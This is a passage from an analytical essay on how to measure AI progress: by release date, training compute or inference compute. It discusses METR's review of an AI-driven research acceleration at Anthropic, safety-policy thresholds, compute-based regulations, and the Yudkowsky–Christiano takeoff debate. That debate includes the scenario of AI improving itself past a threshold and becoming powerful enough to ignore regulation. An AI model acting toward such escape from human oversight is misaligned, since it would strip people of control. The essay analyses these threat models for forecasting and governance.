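speed of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both AI and people. The table uses this formula to show what different increases in labour would do if research compute stayed on its usual path.

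| Research labour multiplied by | Efficiency improves faster by | Overall progress faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 | 3.1 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 | 3.9 times | 2.2 times |

Labour therefore has to increase eightfold to nearly double overall progress. Cotra gives labour and research compute equal weight and estimates that doubling progress takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. That requirement then grows because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and Cotra guesses that it is now about 10 times as much.

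Direct evidence on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers covers almost this whole range. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that delegating AI development to AI systems is speeding up the company's work, and Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, warns that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output if the code is as good as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

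These measures share the weakness that a better model writes more code whatever made it better, so a jump in code output after Mythos Preview arrived could be the result of a larger training run. The jump shows that researchers have a stronger tool, but not that they have already used it to produce stronger models.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also reports a pilot experiment that kept the task constant. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If all research labour sped up that much, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast under the formula. That is a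 sizeable effect for models released four months apart. But the pilot used one task with a clear numerical goal, and it measured human time, not the compute that the models used.

### Hiring, experiments and AI's share

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

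Tadepalli argues that 80% is too high. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test those ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, increasing both labour and research compute 3.1-fold has the same effect as increasing labour alone eightfold. Labour would then account for 55% of the gain in efficiency, and because part of that labour came from hiring, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

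Anthropic could probably afford to expand everything at once. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the company's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualized growth rate of 81-fold. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out Tadepalli's explanation, because a company can run many more experiments without growing its final training runs any faster. However, Tadepalli doesn't have Anthropic's records and infers the extra research compute from the company's incentives.

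The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, METR's higher figure is defensible, since without AI the company would have had neither the ideas nor the compute. If Anthropic would have bought the compute anyway, Tadepalli's accounting is better.

Uncertainty about how much progress has sped up matters more than uncertainty about AI's share of the speedup. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 72% to the old rate. If AI's share is 50%, it adds 45%. But if progress is only 1.1 times as fast, AI adds just 8% even with an 80% share.

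### A late start on reasoning models

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a rival explanation that needs little help from AI. The field's speed-up in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, whose reasoning models then dominated the record scores. Anthropic's scores showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. On this view, the record did not accelerate twice. Two companies each accelerated once, and Anthropic's turn came when it applied reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale.

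The public index fits this account fairly well. In June 2026 the record was still within a point of a trend that began with the first reasoning models, so Anthropic's acceleration had not yet made the whole field faster. The account would also help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, since a baseline starting in March 2024 already contains much of OpenAI's faster period. It also agrees with METR's view that causes other than AI were important at first.

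It explains the timing less well. Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break, so the explanation requires a long delay between adopting the method and using it at scale. It also has to account for the progress of the unreleased models a year later. METR saw internal evidence on both reinforcement learning and algorithmic progress, while nostalgebraist had only the public scores, and METR still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

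### The missing evidence

Readers can't examine why METR reached that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. METR's published list of what it saw but could not discuss includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need that information to separate the effect of better methods from that of more experiments. The public version identifies one researcher's preferred explanation only as a factor other than AI and redacts the rest.

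METR and Anthropic researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted material. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. The public version is therefore better evidence for a substantial acceleration on the AECI than for the 80% figure.

The cause matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which, as Cotra describes it, has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Anthropic crosses it if capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Its private report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated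 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Cotra believes that Anthropic has now crossed the policy's threshold. This is somewhat uncertain because the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, while METR's baseline period includes a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If the company's best earlier pace was 20% above the average for that period, the same recent scores would give a ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.9.

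## Which axis answers which question

Anthropic's policy threshold combines two axes, release date and compute. Other arguments about AI progress also depend on a particular axis, but people often don't name it. The table places the main cases on all three axes, with "unknown" where data are missing.

| Case | By release date | By training compute | By inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | above | unknown | above |
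| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | above | probably above | above |
| GPT-4, 2023 | on trend from GPT-3, above from GPT-3.5 | on OpenAI's own curve, probably above other developers' | unknown |
| o1, 2024 | above | above | near the old curve for short answers, above it for long ones |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | on trend | above | unknown |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | on trend | on or below | unknown |
| GPT-5, 2025 | on trend | above from GPT-4.5, about on trend from GPT-4 | above |
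| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | above Anthropic's trend, about on the field's | unknown | unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | above Google's trend | unknown | unknown |
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | trend about twice as steep | above, by METR's account | unknown |

Most of the models that were clearly ahead of the calendar trend used much more compute of some kind. AlphaGo Zero used it in training, GPT-4 in pretraining and o1 when answering. DeepSeek-V3 is the purest example of a better method with less compute, and it was on the calendar trend. Anthropic's recent progress may be an exception, unless extra compute for experiments explains it.

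Using more compute didn't always put a model ahead of the usual pace of compute growth. GPT-4's increase over PaLM came about half a year early, but GPT-4.5's roughly tenfold increase over GPT-4 took two years, when the usual pace would have taken a year and a half.

The largest jumps came when a new method made extra compute more useful. AlphaGo's neural networks could use GPUs that the older Go programs could not, and reinforcement learning made it useful for o1 to think for longer. In both cases, the curve of performance against compute shifted while the developer also used more compute, so no single axis accounts for the whole jump.

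### How much warning society gets

Warning time has to be measured in calendar time, because institutions can't speed up whenever a technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance, and it held the key meeting almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If technology advanced ten times as fast but people worked no faster, the paper suggests, it would be as if people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

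Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in attacking software. Security teams that had planned around the trend lost that much preparation time, whether Anthropic had found a better method or bought more chips.

Warning time is measured in months, whether the warning comes from a model's release, earlier access to it or its developer's compute. Counting from the release date starts the clock too late. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before the public saw it, and Anthropic's staff had an early Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. A government with access to the developers could have used that time. Compute can also give an earlier sign than any benchmark, because a company has to obtain the chips before it can train the model.

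For a distant milestone, a change in the rate of progress matters more than a single jump. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, illustrates this with o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one month of human work would take about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at the earlier pace of one doubling every 218 days. A model that immediately doubled the horizon would bring the milestone forward by only 218 days. If every later doubling took half as long, the milestone would come 2.4 years sooner.

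### Whether a small step can bring a large gain

Some arguments about danger depend on how steeply capability rises with compute. A developer might use slightly more compute in a training run and get a model with a new and dangerous skill. A chart by date can't show how likely this is, because it doesn't show how much the compute increased. Estimating the likelihood requires plotting capability against compute, preferably with the method held constant.

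General measures of capability have mostly improved smoothly with compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, and Jones found no spikes in Hex performance. Individual skills are less predictable. GPT-4 reversed the earlier trend on Hindsight Neglect, and Owen found large errors when predicting performance on single tasks. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that a particular skill will improve smoothly.

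o1 shows that a small increase in one input can bring a large gain, since its extra training took relatively little compute. But compute for the final run wasn't the only input. OpenAI had also paid for research and failed experiments, and o1 used far more compute per answer. If the horizontal axis showed everything OpenAI had spent on reasoning, the step might look ordinary. Nobody outside the company can draw that chart.

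The right axis depends on whose work matters. An estimate of how hard it was to discover reasoning training should include the experiments that led to it, while an estimate of how easily others can copy it should include only the copier's work, which can be as little as Muennighoff and colleagues' 26-minute training run.

### Whether research is speeding up

Here the calendar rate is the starting point, but the growth of inputs has to come off it. In the simple model, subtracting the growth of training compute leaves the yearly gain in efficiency, in orders of magnitude:

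gE = (points per year ÷ b) − gC

A rise in gE can still come from hiring or from more experiments, so those inputs have to be taken into account too.

Subtracting the growth in compute can remove some of AI's own contribution. Suppose a company spends revenue from its AI products on chips and uses them to build a better model. AI has then helped to build its successor, but the correction leaves that help out. This is right for measuring research productivity, but a measure of whether AI progress feeds on itself should include at least the compute that AI revenue paid for. METR and Tadepalli's disagreement over AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is partly about whether to count that compute.

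### Who can afford a capability

Training compute determines how many companies can build a model, but inference cost matters more for how many people can use it. At its high setting, the early o3 cost about $4,560 per puzzle, so it would have been worth using immediately on a task of similar difficulty worth $5,000. If the cost falls five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a task worth $500 becomes worth automating after 12 to 16 months, and one worth $50 after two to three years.

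But price is an imperfect guide to access. Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public at any price, while anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model. Prices also include a profit margin or a subsidy, and they can be unstable, as when ARC Prize repriced an o3 run tenfold. For a few very valuable uses, the price hardly matters. A criminal group that expects to make millions from one software exploit can pay several thousand dollars for it, so serious misuse could start before the capability becomes cheap.

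### If compute growth slows

Developers buy more compute over time, so a sceptic can argue that a trend by date only reflects rising budgets, since the passage of time doesn't improve a model. This makes little difference to a forecast as long as budgets keep growing at the usual rate. If they stop doing so, a forecast that extends the trend by date will predict too much progress.

Whitfill and colleagues built a model for that case. They assume that METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, so it grows when either training compute or algorithmic efficiency does. They then assume that efficiency, A, improves through experiments, which take compute, E:

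yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant λ controls how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate is steady only when the top and bottom grow equally fast, so efficiency ends up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the result is

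growth of horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where all growth rates are logarithmic, and e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. **If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.** Better methods can't make up for the lost compute, because they depend on it too.

The formula requires e to stay constant, and Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimate e at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains appeared to level off at the top of the range.

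The model was then applied to OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute keeps growing at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with extending the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

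The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the slow period passes before AI reaches them. Milestones that AI would reach before 2028 are hardly affected. If returns to compute diminish, as the levelling off suggests, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

In its original paper, METR predicted that limits on compute would cause a milder slowdown in the time horizon's growth, because companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

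That small change depends on OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of only 1.6 a year, and AI labour could grow much faster. The main model assumes that labour is not the bottleneck, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own methods ever faster without more compute. METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against that assumption, unless the company's experimental compute also grew faster.

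The model also leaves out inference compute, which o1 and o3 used more of than earlier models. Some of the past growth in the horizon may have come from longer thinking, which a slowdown in research budgets would affect less directly. The 2019 to 2025 trend is also out of date. Epoch AI found that the horizon started growing 40% faster in late 2024, so the forecast years are probably too late even if the estimated delays are about right. The calculation is most useful as a warning against extending a calendar trend past the point where compute is likely to keep pace.

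### The takeoff dispute

The same choice of axis comes up in an older argument about "takeoff", the passage from AI with limited effects to AI that far exceeds human ability. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that in 2008 the economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky takeoff would be gradual, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Christiano later defended a much faster version of gradual change, and expects the world economy to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling.

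World output now grows at around 3% a year, and doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano's test uses dates, but its reasoning is about inputs. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one. That system would already be worth a great deal, so competing companies would have built and sold it. Large jumps happen mainly in fields where people have invested little. On this account, AlphaGo came early because a large laboratory took up a problem that had been left to individual programmers, and it was early by only a few years. Once companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, nobody should be able to get so far ahead for so little money.

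Yudkowsky accepts that powerful systems have precursors but denies that the precursors must have similar effects. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery behind human intelligence, yet they haven't developed even a small fraction of human technology. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads, on average, to slightly less than one more, and grows explosively if it leads to slightly more than one. AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold, and a small design change could take a developer across it.

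Yudkowsky also rejects economic growth as a warning sign, because regulation and slow adoption could keep output close to its usual path until an AI is powerful enough to ignore them. Capability could therefore advance a long way with almost no sign of it on Christiano's chart.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) explicitly links inputs to dates. It defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. To estimate that time, it divides the extra effective compute the second system needs, in orders of magnitude, by how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run. Davidson's best guess for the extra compute is four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible.

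A simple version of Davidson's model includes only human investment and gives an average speed of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. A more detailed simulation adds bottlenecks, which lengthen takeoff to about 12 years, and then AI's own contribution to research and the economy, which shortens it to about five. When Davidson varied the assumptions across many runs, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of outcomes ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

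Recent growth has been faster than the rate used in the simple version. At the industry rate used above for Anthropic, 1.13 orders of magnitude a year, growth of four orders of magnitude would take 3.5 years without any further acceleration. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, it would take a little under two years.

In Davidson's model, capability rises without a jump when plotted against effective compute, but it rises alarmingly fast in calendar time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous all the way. Christiano can therefore be right that progress is continuous even if society gets very little time.

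The model assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research, so it can't settle Yudkowsky's objection. A narrow gap between the two systems can only roughly imitate a threshold. Crossing a gap of one order of magnitude would take about eleven months at the recent rate, whereas Yudkowsky has in mind thresholds that AI might cross in weeks or hours. Davidson recognizes this limit of the model and used judgement to adjust the final estimates for it.

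The cases in the table support parts of both positions. GPT-4's predictable loss and the smooth curves for Hex fit Christiano's view. o1 is closer to Yudkowsky's, because a modest amount of extra training changed what longer thinking could achieve, though scores probably rose smoothly during that training. Christiano would predict Anthropic's acceleration, since AI that does part of the research should speed it up before AI can do all of it, but the acceleration doesn't rule out a later threshold. None of the cases involves AI that can do research without people, which is where the two disagree most.

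### Rules in FLOP, days and perplexity

A rule also has to use some axis, and a developer can comply with it while making a jump on another.

| Rule | Axis | Jump it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | training compute | a better method below the threshold |
| California's SB 53, 10^26 FLOP | training compute | the same, up to a higher level |
| Anthropic's former trigger for testing | effective compute and time | a sudden gain in one skill |
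| Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | calendar time | a large gain within a single training run |
| Altman and Brockman's proposed limits | text prediction | gains from reinforcement learning or longer thinking |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 exceeded that threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which scored higher than GPT-4, used a third of the threshold. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so it covers neither model.

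A fixed compute threshold also allows more capability every year. If efficiency has tripled every year since March 2023, a run of 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 achieves what would have taken about 6 × 10^26 FLOP with GPT-4's methods, or 29 times GPT-4's compute. Both figures are too high if most efficiency gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

The two laws cover some indirect routes. The EU counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, and lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither law counts the compute used to produce longer answers for users. A FLOP threshold is practical because a developer knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts, so the rule can apply before anyone has a dangerous model to test. It is a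 reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tried to account for better methods. It required full testing when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one tested, or when six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. At the usual growth of 13.5-fold a year, effective compute quadruples in a little over six months, so the two conditions were met at about the same time. At 1.9 times that pace, it would quadruple in about three and a half months.

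The trigger of a fourfold increase in effective compute would have caught a step like o1, whose gain was equivalent to a much larger increase. It would be less reliable for a model that became much better at writing exploits but only slightly better in general. It also relied on the company's own estimate of effective compute, which outsiders would have found hard to check.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a rule based on time: waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, as part of a larger plan that includes outside testing. The wait would slow the loop in which each AI speeds up work on its successor. It would not affect a jump that comes from a larger training run or a human idea, because the stronger model already exists when the wait begins. The rule would also require a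 measure of capability to decide which models count as "much stronger".

The same number of days covers more progress when AI advances faster. On Anthropic's internal index, 90 days added 3.7 points at the old rate and adds about 7 at the new one. A developer's compute can also grow during a wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months, which would give a developer about 40% more after 90 days.

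Gan studies this effect in a much longer pause agreed between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the lagging country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need less than six, because it would have far more chips, even though neither country's models had improved. This leaves the leading country less and less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

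Gan also models a delay before the leading country can use new models for research, which is close to Amodei's proposal. If the other country keeps racing, the delay lowers the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raises the world's, because the rival can catch up when AI is already very capable. The scenario is illustrative and its payoffs are assumed, so it shows how a waiting period could backfire but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

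OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limiting capability itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Laboratories would agree on changing limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring this by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 10 means that a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

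Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP because it would reflect the gains from an efficient pretraining run like DeepSeek-V3's as well as those from an expensive one. But a restriction based on perplexity would probably have applied to GPT-4.5 before o1, even though o1 scored 5 points higher on the ECI, because o1's gains didn't come from better text prediction.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, and so encourage the kind of jump that the limit is least able to detect.

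Direct tests of dangerous skills avoid some of these gaps, because a test of exploit writing detects an improvement whatever caused it. But they require at least a partly trained model, and the result depends on how much inference compute the testers allow. For example, Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits only in the longer attempts. A rule based on such tests would have to specify the time and compute allowed for each attempt, and raise both as longer attempts became affordable.
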